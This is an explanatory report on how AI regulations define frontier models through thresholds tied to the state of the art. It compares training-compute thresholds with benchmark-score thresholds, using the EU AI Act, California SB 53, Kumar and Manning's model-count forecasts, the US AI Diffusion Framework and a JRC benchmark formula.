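# Measuring the state of the art for regulatory triggers indexed to frontier AI

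## What a trigger indexed to the frontier has to measure

Several governments have written rules that apply only to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can handle many unrelated tasks. Lawmakers single them out because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts it, nobody can readily predict before training what they will be able to do, and some of their abilities stay unknown for a while afterwards. Each of these rules needs a trigger, a test that determines which models it covers.

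A regulatory trigger can be a fixed figure, such as a certain amount of training compute. An indexed trigger covers a model because of its position relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as those models advance. Applying an indexed trigger requires measuring where the most advanced models stand and expressing the result as a compute figure, a score or a list of names. This result is the reference point. The margin is how far below it a model may fall and still be covered.

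### An indexed definition and a fixed one

The leading legal example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places extra duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity, on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Classification depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), in the official wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* page, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't include a score, a list of models or a date.

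Article 51 turns the definition into a classification rule. Under its first paragraph, given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors must judge with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also belongs if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the second paragraph, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

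So the Act pairs an indexed definition with a fixed presumption, and the two can diverge. The legislators expected this. In the preamble (*Recital 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu), they called the amount of computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and described the threshold as an initial one. They wanted regulators to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve, supplement it with benchmarks, and choose measures that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do this, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

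In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time and does not take the phrase "to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". Elsewhere it refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations may still argue that it is behind the most advanced models, and nobody can settle that argument without a reference point.

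California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold that stays fixed until the legislature changes it, although a state department must review the definition every year. The bill defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text). This is ten times the European threshold. Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026) that New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill also use 10^26.

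The Californian law's purpose is still relative to the frontier. The legislature declared a need for legislation "to track the frontier", but the threshold it set is a fixed number. A fixed number lightens the burden of proof. An official applying SB 53 needs one fact about one model, while an official applying Article 3(64) needs facts about that model and its strongest rivals, whose developers may be elsewhere and may not want to share them.

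### Compute, benchmarks and the conditions of a test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 3(67) of the EU Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers store as a string of digits and an exponent. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to the number of times the beads of an abacus move during a calculation.

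Developers can estimate the figure in two ways, and the Commission's guidelines work through both. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation. Its training compute was therefore 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion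 training tokens would take about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formulas are simple, but someone has to decide which compute to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments, and for training a "parent" model that the developer uses for distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another. They also allow a 30% error in the reported estimate. Two regulators with different accounting rules could therefore get different figures for the same model.

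A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions that testers use to compare models. If a benchmark has 500 programming problems and a model solves 400, its score is 80%.

That score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software, tools and settings through which testers run a model. Sexton uses the word for products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which let a model operate a computer. The same model will probably score higher on the 500 problems if the harness lets it run its code, read the error message and try again than if it can only type a single answer.

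Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. One team might send each problem once with a one-line instruction, while another spends two weeks rewriting the instructions and lets the model make ten attempts. The two teams could honestly publish very different results for the same model under the same harness.

### Five choices in one invented rule

Suppose a country requires an outside safety test for every model on sale there that comes close to the frontier. Before an official can apply "close to the frontier", the drafters have to decide what quantity to measure, which models count towards the frontier, on what date to take the reading, what margin counts as close, and which body declares the result. The rule and the models below are fictional.

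| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score (of 100) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | 84 | On sale in the country |
| Birch | 2 × 10^25 | 80 | On sale in the country |
| Cedar | 5 × 10^25 | 61 | On sale in the country |
| Elm | 6 × 10^26 | 86 | On sale abroad only |
| Fir | 2 × 10^27 | 93 | In use only inside its developer |

The quantity measured affects which models the rule covers. In this example, only the three models on sale in the country count. If the drafters choose training compute and a margin of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), Alder sets the reference point at 4 × 10^26 and the line falls at 4 × 10^25, so the rule covers Alder and Cedar but not Birch. If they choose benchmark scores and a margin of ten points, the line falls at 74, so the rule covers Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

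Both answers are arithmetically correct. Birch might be a distilled model, and Maldonado points out that distillation produces smaller models with much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that stacked proxies tend to stop serving their purpose. In favour of compute, it notes that developers can estimate it before training begins and that outsiders can check it more easily than a claim about ability. Testers generally cannot measure capabilities until the model exists.

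A quantity can also stop being a useful measure. In the 1990s, US export controls defined supercomputers by millions of theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, and the unit itself eventually became obsolete.

If the drafters settle on compute, they must next decide which models count towards the frontier. This can be a wider group than the models the rule covers. If Elm counts because it is on sale somewhere in the world, the reference point rises to 6 × 10^26 and the line to 6 × 10^25, so the rule no longer covers Cedar. If Fir counts as well, the line rises to 2 × 10^26. A score-based rule that counted Fir would have its line raised to 83 and would no longer cover Birch, because of a result that perhaps nobody outside Fir's developer could check.

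The European text leaves room for argument over whether unreleased models count. Article 3(63) excludes from the term "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. Read literally, this would also exclude a developer's unreleased models from the most advanced models of Article 3(64), however capable they were. Partial releases are even harder to classify. Sexton's memo, dated May 2026, lists seven frontier models, one from each of seven companies, and he notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations. A drafter would have to specify whether a model that a few dozen firms can use is on the market.

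The measurement date matters because the frontier moves while developers are training. Suppose the country counts every model on sale anywhere and measures the frontier each January, which sets the line at 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the year. Fir goes on sale in March, and in June another company finishes a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The rule covers this model if the line is set in January, but not if officials update it continuously, because Fir would have raised it to 2 × 10^26. An annual line lets a company know its obligations before it starts a training run. A continuously updated line tracks the frontier more closely, but a company planning in February could not have known where it would be in June.

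Lawmakers have tried both ends of this range. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time its developer notifies it, which can be before training ends. An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, instead fixed the comparison to 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and those whose performance would match what that amount of compute could achieve in 2024, so the performance threshold would not have risen as models improved. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better once it is on the market, so a score from release day may later prove too low.

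The margin determines how many models behind the leader the rule covers. With Elm's 6 × 10^26 as the reference point, a factor of ten covers only Alder among the three models on sale in the country. A factor of a hundred lowers the line to 6 × 10^24 and covers all three. With no margin, the rule covers none of them, because none matches Elm. Article 3(64) has a milder form of this problem. "Match or exceed" leaves no margin below the most advanced models, so the only slack comes from the plural "models". The definition is easier to meet if ten models count among the most advanced than if two do, and the Act does not specify the number.

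The last question is who declares the result. It could be a ministry, a testing institute, a private organisation that tracks models, or the developers themselves. The choice matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose Elm's developer reports 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the country accepts the Commission's 30% tolerance. The true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^26, so the line could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25. Cedar, at 5 × 10^25, is inside or outside depending on which value the body adopts, and a court may later ask what authority the body had to choose that value. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an American statute that compares models with those of an earlier year but does not expressly empower an agency to translate this into an updated compute figure. Companies could challenge any figure the agency published.

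### What a wrong reference point costs

If the reference point is too low, the line is too low as well and covers ordinary models. In the invented country, this happens if officials overlook Elm, because the line falls back to 4 × 10^25 and Cedar's developer has to pay for a safety test of a mediocre model. Maldonado calls this over-inclusion "a compliance tax", in the form of audits, risk frameworks and reports. She adds that it blurs the distinction between frontier models and the much larger number of merely capable ones, making an exceptional regime less targeted.

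A reference point that is too high exempts models that the rule should cover. If officials believe a rumour of a released model with a 6 × 10^27 training run, the threshold rises to 6 × 10^26 and Alder, the strongest model on sale in the country, is no longer covered. The result is whatever harm the safety test would have caught. That may be none, or it may be on the scale that frontier laws exist to prevent, which SB 53 sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

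A company that the rule covers by mistake has a reason to complain and the figures to support its complaint, while a company that the rule omits by mistake has no reason to report the error and usually no duty to. A regulator that corrects its reference point only in response to complaints will therefore tend to push it upwards. Uncertainty is a separate problem, because companies that cannot tell where the threshold is may comply needlessly or break the rule without knowing it, as *Legal Considerations* observes.

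An accurate reference point for the frontier does not guarantee that models below the threshold are safe. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Four ways to find the reference point

Proposals for obtaining the number or the list fall into four groups. The first would cover every model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest known training run. The second would use top benchmark scores. For example, a study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, condenses results on many existing benchmarks into a few capability measures and uses those to identify high-impact models. The third would rank models and cover the top few, however far apart they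 are. The fourth would have a public body decide. Maldonado, for example, would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

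## Indexing to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use the term "frontier-connected threshold" for a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. Their main example covers models whose training compute is within one order of magnitude of that run's.

### Why compute suits a first filter

Compute is a single number that developers can estimate before training. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Large runs are expensive enough that developers plan them carefully. On the paper's optimistic assumption about chip prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute a run used without seeing the model's design or data.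 Compute is also hard to game. A developer could tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark with little loss of real ability, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model.

Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose, and they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". On some tasks, performance fell for a while as models grew, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly.

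Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute is a crude measure of risk, it should serve as an initial filter. Regulators usually have to trade ease of measurement against closeness to the risk, so the duties a measure triggers should match its quality. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, which are harder to get but more closely tied to the risk, should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Precautions can apply from the start if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use simple measures as filters. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess systemic risks, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant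 before it orders a full ecological study.

Heim and Koessler make this argument for compute thresholds in general and do not propose a formula for updating them. Like the Commission, they read Article 3(64) as a moving standard, which would require the Commission to update its 10^25 figure as the frontier advances. They also list reasons to lower a threshold, such as better training methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the covered models are harmless or a growing number of small firms above the threshold. An index to the largest run to date can only go up, so it can automate only increases.

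### How many models each kind of line would cover

Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, compares the workload under fixed and indexed lines. It uses the Notable Models database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The database has compute estimates for more than 450 models, each of which meets at least one criterion for notability, such as 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or a million monthly users. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to enter the database.

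They first project the total compute available for all AI work, including both training and running models. The historical data give growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast by Romeo Dean gives 3.4. They weight Dean's figure three times as heavily, a choice they call subjective, and get 4.1 times a year. They then assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

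The next input is the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest run. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and the largest run of 2022 took 15%. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%. For 2025 to 2028, they sample lower shares more often because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.

Finally, they divide the rest of the compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data the division follows a simple rule:

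A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that went into models of that size or smaller. The exponent k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run use 10% of the compute, and larger models use the other 90%. The simulation draws models at random in each size band until the band's compute is used up, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

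| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed thresholds capture more models each year, while the indexed threshold captures a median of 14 to 16 a year. The first two rows are running totals and the third counts only new models, so the gap between 165 and 15 exaggerates the difference. Based on the medians, a regulator would have about 48 new cases in 2028 under the 10^25 threshold, still about three times the 15 under the indexed one.

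The flat row also owes a good deal to the way the model works. Suppose k is 1 and the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute T. Models within a factor of ten of it share 0.9T, and a typical model in that band, taking the geometric mean, uses about sT/3.16. The number of models is therefore about

0.9T ÷ (sT/3.16) ≈ 2.8/s

The total T cancels, so the count depends only on the largest run's share, however fast compute grows. Kumar and Manning draw that share from the same distribution every year from 2025 to 2028. A share of 50% gives about 6 models, 5% gives about 57, and the middle of their distribution, near 16%, gives about 18. The forecast therefore supports the claim that an indexed threshold brings a steady workload if the concentration of training compute stays as it was. If twenty companies train at the same scale, the workload rises several times over. In 2024,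 the largest run in the database, OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used only about a tenth of the total, and the simulation puts 31 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge several limits. The database leaves out models that nobody found notable, so their medians are probably too low, especially for models far behind the frontier. Some parameters rest on only six yearly data points. If more compute goes to smaller models than the database suggests (k between 0.5 and 0.7), their median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 359. They ran these variations only for fixed thresholds, so the effect on the indexed count is less clear. They also checked the simulation against 2020 to 2023, when 7, 19, 16 and 11 models fell within one order of magnitude of the largest run. Every count was inside the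 predicted interval, but this is modest support because the intervals were wide (5 to 34 for 2021) and they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

Epoch's counts are a somewhat better test. For the end of 2024, the simulation gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run from the data. Epoch's count reached 30 in April 2025, after six additions in two months. At that pace, the total for the end of 2025 would be about 55, which is above the forecast median of 45 but inside the interval. Epoch had also counted two models above 10^26 by April, and the forecast for the end of the year was 3 to 11. These counts don't test the indexed line, because that requires a figure for the largest run at each release date.

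### A worked line

As of September 2025, Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that is the largest run, a threshold one order of magnitude lower would be 5 × 10^25. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, which is 25 times less than Grok 4 but still twice the EU's fixed threshold. The indexed rule would therefore no longer cover GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

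In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, is exactly at the threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the rule covers it, because that depends on the words "within" and "more than". Clearer wording would not settle the question, because Epoch has to infer most of these figures from outside the companies and its estimates may be far off.

The number of models covered depends heavily on the margin. At half an order of magnitude, the threshold rises to about 1.6 × 10^26 and covers only Grok 4 of the four models. At one and a half orders, it falls to about 1.6 × 10^25 and covers all four. In the forecast, the narrower margin covers a median of 6 to 8 new models a year, and the wider one covers 20 to 24.

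Kumar and Manning also sketch how a regulator might run such a rule. The regulator would record the size of the largest existing model at the start of a period, say three months. The rule would cover any model trained in that period that was larger than the recorded size or within one order of magnitude of it. A training run longer than three months could still start under one threshold and finish under another.

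Outliers complicate the choice of which runs count towards the frontier. Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo family, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, from their data as outliers. They also set aside 2018, when an image-recognition model accounted for about 78% of the recorded training compute. Forecasters can exclude outliers, but a regulator that indexes a threshold to the largest run depends entirely on a single data point. If the rule counts specialised models, or general models that used a lot of compute to little effect, a run unrelated to the risk it addresses can raise the threshold.

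### Which compute to count

Developers use compute in several stages, and two runs are comparable only if the same stages are counted for both. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, has traditionally used the most compute. Fine-tuning follows, using a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. This later stage often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to make the better ones more likely.

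Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws that justify using compute as a measure describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model). Downstream companies may also fine-tune the same model hundreds of times, and measuring each version would be a heavy burden. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, and they would account for this by including a safety buffer when setting the threshold. Their figures date from 2024. The assumption that later stages add little compute would fail for a developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

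European law counts more than the largest training run. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all the computation used to enhance a model before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This wording should also cover reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines do the same, apart from the exclusions already noted, and drew on work for the Joint Research Centre that included a study of compute thresholds.

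An accounting rule that raises every model's compute by the same proportion affects a fixed threshold but not an indexed one. If counting synthetic data added 20% to every model, a fixed line at 10^25 FLOP would cover models that it had previously missed, while an indexed line would rise by 20% along with them. The accounting rule does affect an indexed threshold when developers divide their compute differently. Suppose the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run consisted of equal parts pre-training and reinforcement learning, and a rival's model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and almost nothing else. The rival's model falls below the line of 5 × 10^25 if all compute counts, but it is covered if only pre-training counts, because the line drops to 2.5 × 10^25.

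Techniques that reuse an existing model are harder to account for. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. They estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saves between 20% and 76%. They recommend that regulators allow for these savings when calculating a reused model's compute, but warn that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

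If the threshold is one order of magnitude below the largest training run, a company that distils a frontier model could come close to its performance with a tenth of the compute and end up at or just below the threshold. The Commission's exclusion of the parent model's compute would keep it there. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustment, a distilled model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own could count as 3 × 10^26, well above the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25. To apply the adjustment, the regulator would have to know that the developer had used distillation, which it can't tell from the compute figure.

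Rules and proposals usually set a threshold for when the extra training of a modified model matters. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because its effect on performance becomes statistically significant at about 14.4%, where the gain is roughly 2%. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model when its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 set an absolute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and also required a cost of more than $10 million.

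An indexed rule especially needs to specify how much of the original model's training compute a modified copy inherits. If every modified copy of the largest model inherits that model's full compute, every copy is within the margin, and a line meant to cover fifteen models a year could cover thousands. If copies inherit nothing, a developer can buy or download a model just below the line and train it further without ever crossing it. A threshold for modifications is a compromise between these outcomes. Kumar and Manning exclude modified models from their forecast and say that actual coverage could be higher as a result.

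### The AI Diffusion Framework's open-weight clause

One US regulation tied a compute threshold to a leading model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. This export-control rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to other countries. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Bureau thought the danger of theft or diversion was greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier".

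The basic control on weights started from a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training exceeded that threshold. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt. This left a gap, since a company could take a published model, train it much further and keep the result private.

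The clause that dealt with this gap contained the index. Another law firm's alert, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, explains that the control reached a model derived from an open-weight one only if the additional training exceeded the higher of two figures. One was 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The other was 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If W is the compute of that leading open-weight model, then

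line = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × W

So the text did tie at least part of the control on weights to the leading open-weight model. The index would have no effect until W passed 10^26, when a quarter of W would exceed the fixed figure. Pistillo and Villalobos, using Epoch's data from late December 2024, knew of no model of any kind above 10^26. When the rule appeared in January 2025, the Bureau therefore needed to know only that no published model had passed 10^26, which was far easier to establish than the value of W.

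Once one did, somebody would have had to estimate its training compute, and the formula doesn't specify who. A leading open-weight run of 4 × 10^26 would have raised the threshold to 10^26. Anyone can count a published model's parameters (P), but the usual estimate of 6 × P × D also needs the number of training tokens (D), which can't be read from the weights. Exporters would have had to rely on the developer's word or an outside estimate, and the developer could easily have been a foreign company with no duty to tell the US government anything.

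The clause seems never to have been put to this test. The Federal Register's record for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links its identification number to the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists it as defunct. The drafting still has some merit, because the fixed floor let the rule work from the first day without any reference point, and limiting the reference group to published models kept secret runs out of the calculation.

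### Better methods and computation at the time of use

Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability if developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less of it. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024, from data ending in 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The estimate is old for this field, and the current rate may well be different.

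Users can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model answers, for example by having it work through a long chain of reasoning or compare many attempts. The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI did not count this inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute usually substitutes for about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that a 100,000- to million-fold increase substitutes for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Using a model this way is expensive, but an attacker who needs one good answer may be willing to pay, and a hundredfold saving in training compute is ten times the one-order-of-magnitude margin.

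The usual reply is that an indexed threshold compares models of the same period. If a better training method spreads to every developer, the model trained with the most compute is probably still among the strongest. The same goes for inference, since the developer of the largest model can spend heavily on it too. Heim and Koessler add that improvements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that some of them work better on larger models. On this view, compute only has to sort models of the same period roughly, because closer tests come afterwards.

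The reply answers the objection for progress that all developers share, but does little to answer it for methods that only some use. Distillation is the clearest case because it specifically benefits companies trailing the leader. Indexing also lets exempt models become more capable in absolute terms. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, in line with the historical trend, a line at 5 × 10^25 FLOP this year moves to 2 × 10^26 next year. If better methods also make each operation worth three times as much, a model just below next year's line is worth about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at this year's efficiency, more than the 5 × 10^26 run that set the reference point. Within about a year, models as strong as today's leader would be exempt. That suits a rule concerned with unknown abilities at the frontier, but it is a serious flaw in a rule meant to stop a particular harm. Kumar and Manning leave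 open whether risk depends on absolute compute or distance from the frontier.

The filter argument supports a wide margin, because models below the line never get the closer tests. Widening the margin from one order of magnitude to one and a half adds about six to eight models a year at the forecast's medians. The wider margin leaves a factor of about three to spare after a tenfold saving from distillation, but a hundredfold cut in training compute, made up for with inference, would still put a model below the line.

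## Indexing to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores measure capability directly, so they can identify a capable model that a compute threshold misses because its developer used distillation to train it with little compute. They also fit the wording of the EU AI Act more closely. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those "recorded" in the most advanced models, and such a record would presumably consist of test results.

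### What scores can catch

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) lists average ability scores for fifteen language models, from 0.57 for the weakest to 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from a larger model, averages 4.13, while Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averages 3.73. For a given amount of training data, compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so a ranking by training compute would normally put the LLaMA model higher.

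Besides distillation, differences in the quality of training data can cause such reversals. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) note in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that capability depends heavily on data quality, which a count of operations leaves out. They also argue that benchmark scores take little extra work to collect, because developers already run their models on the well-known benchmarks. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the test, whereas a compute figure usually comes from the developer. However, scores are available only after training.

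### From four scores to one number

Hobbhahn and his co-authors wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and it contains the most detailed proposal for turning scores into a legal line. They suggest a basket of six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
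- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software using tools
- MLE-bench, in which it carries out machine-learning projects

The last two are expensive to run, so the study uses subsets of them, such as 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. To enter the basket, a benchmark should be widely accepted (more than 100 citations is one suggested sign), public, and not yet saturated, and it should test something the others don't. Running it should take no more than roughly $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's work.

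The worked formula uses the first four benchmarks and the results of 33 models, most of them from 2024. The analyst first standardises the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average of the 33 models and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A result of +1 then means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark, and no benchmark dominates the total just because its scores vary more.

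Principal component analysis then combines the standardised scores. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot, with its MMLU-Pro score on the horizontal axis and its GPQA-diamond score on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a stretched cloud that slopes upwards. The line along the length of the cloud is the first principal component. Models differ more along this line than along any other straight line, so a model's position on it is the best single-number summary of its two scores. A second component, at right angles to the first, captures the largest remaining differences. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions and can't be drawn, but the calculation is the same.

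If p is the weight that the first component gives a benchmark, x the model's score, m the average and s the spread, then

Score = sum over the benchmarks of p × (x − m) ÷ s

Because p, m and s stay the same for every new model, the formula reduces to multiplication and one subtraction:

Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, b its result on GPQA-diamond, c on MATH-level-5 and d on HumanEval.

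A model with average results on all four tests scores about zero. GPT-4o, the study's reference model, scores 0.99, and any model that scores at least that high is covered.

Suppose a new model scores 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, 0.55 on GPQA-diamond, 0.80 on MATH-level-5 and 0.90 on HumanEval. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.95, 1.80, 1.84 and 1.78, which add up to 7.37. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 2.12, so the model falls on the covered side of the line.

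The inputs must be fractions between 0 and 1, as they are in the study's first annex. Putting GPT-4o's published fractions into the formula gives 0.98, which agrees with the annex's 0.993 apart from rounding in the coefficients. If scores were entered as percentages (1 instead of 0.01), a model with 1% on every test would score 4.90 and appear to beat every model in the study.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
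|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference model) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

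Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, counting GPT-4o itself. The elaborate weighting has little effect on this result, since a plain average of the four raw scores picks out the same nine. After standardising, the first component gives the four benchmarks almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each, and the coefficients differ mainly because the scores on each benchmark have different spreads. The study recommends a simplified version along these lines to regulators that want the simplest reasonable method. Regulators using it can also set the weights according to what they think matters.

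### Who chooses the reference model

Hobbhahn and his co-authors call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic for July 2025. They leave the real choice to the enforcement authority, which would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. The choice of model has a far larger effect than the weights. If the authority had picked o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scores 2.79, the line would cover two of the 33 models instead of nine.

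The formula therefore ranks models but doesn't locate the frontier. The study advises setting the line between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. To do this, the authority must already know which models belong to the group, and Article 3(64) leaves that open. Also, if the authority chooses a reference model some way behind the leader, it sets the reference point and the margin in a single decision, so nobody can tell from the number 0.99 how much of the gap was deliberate.

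The threshold changes only when the authority updates it, not whenever a stronger model appears. The study recommends updating it every six months and leaves open whether the method is suitable for deciding which models fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules.

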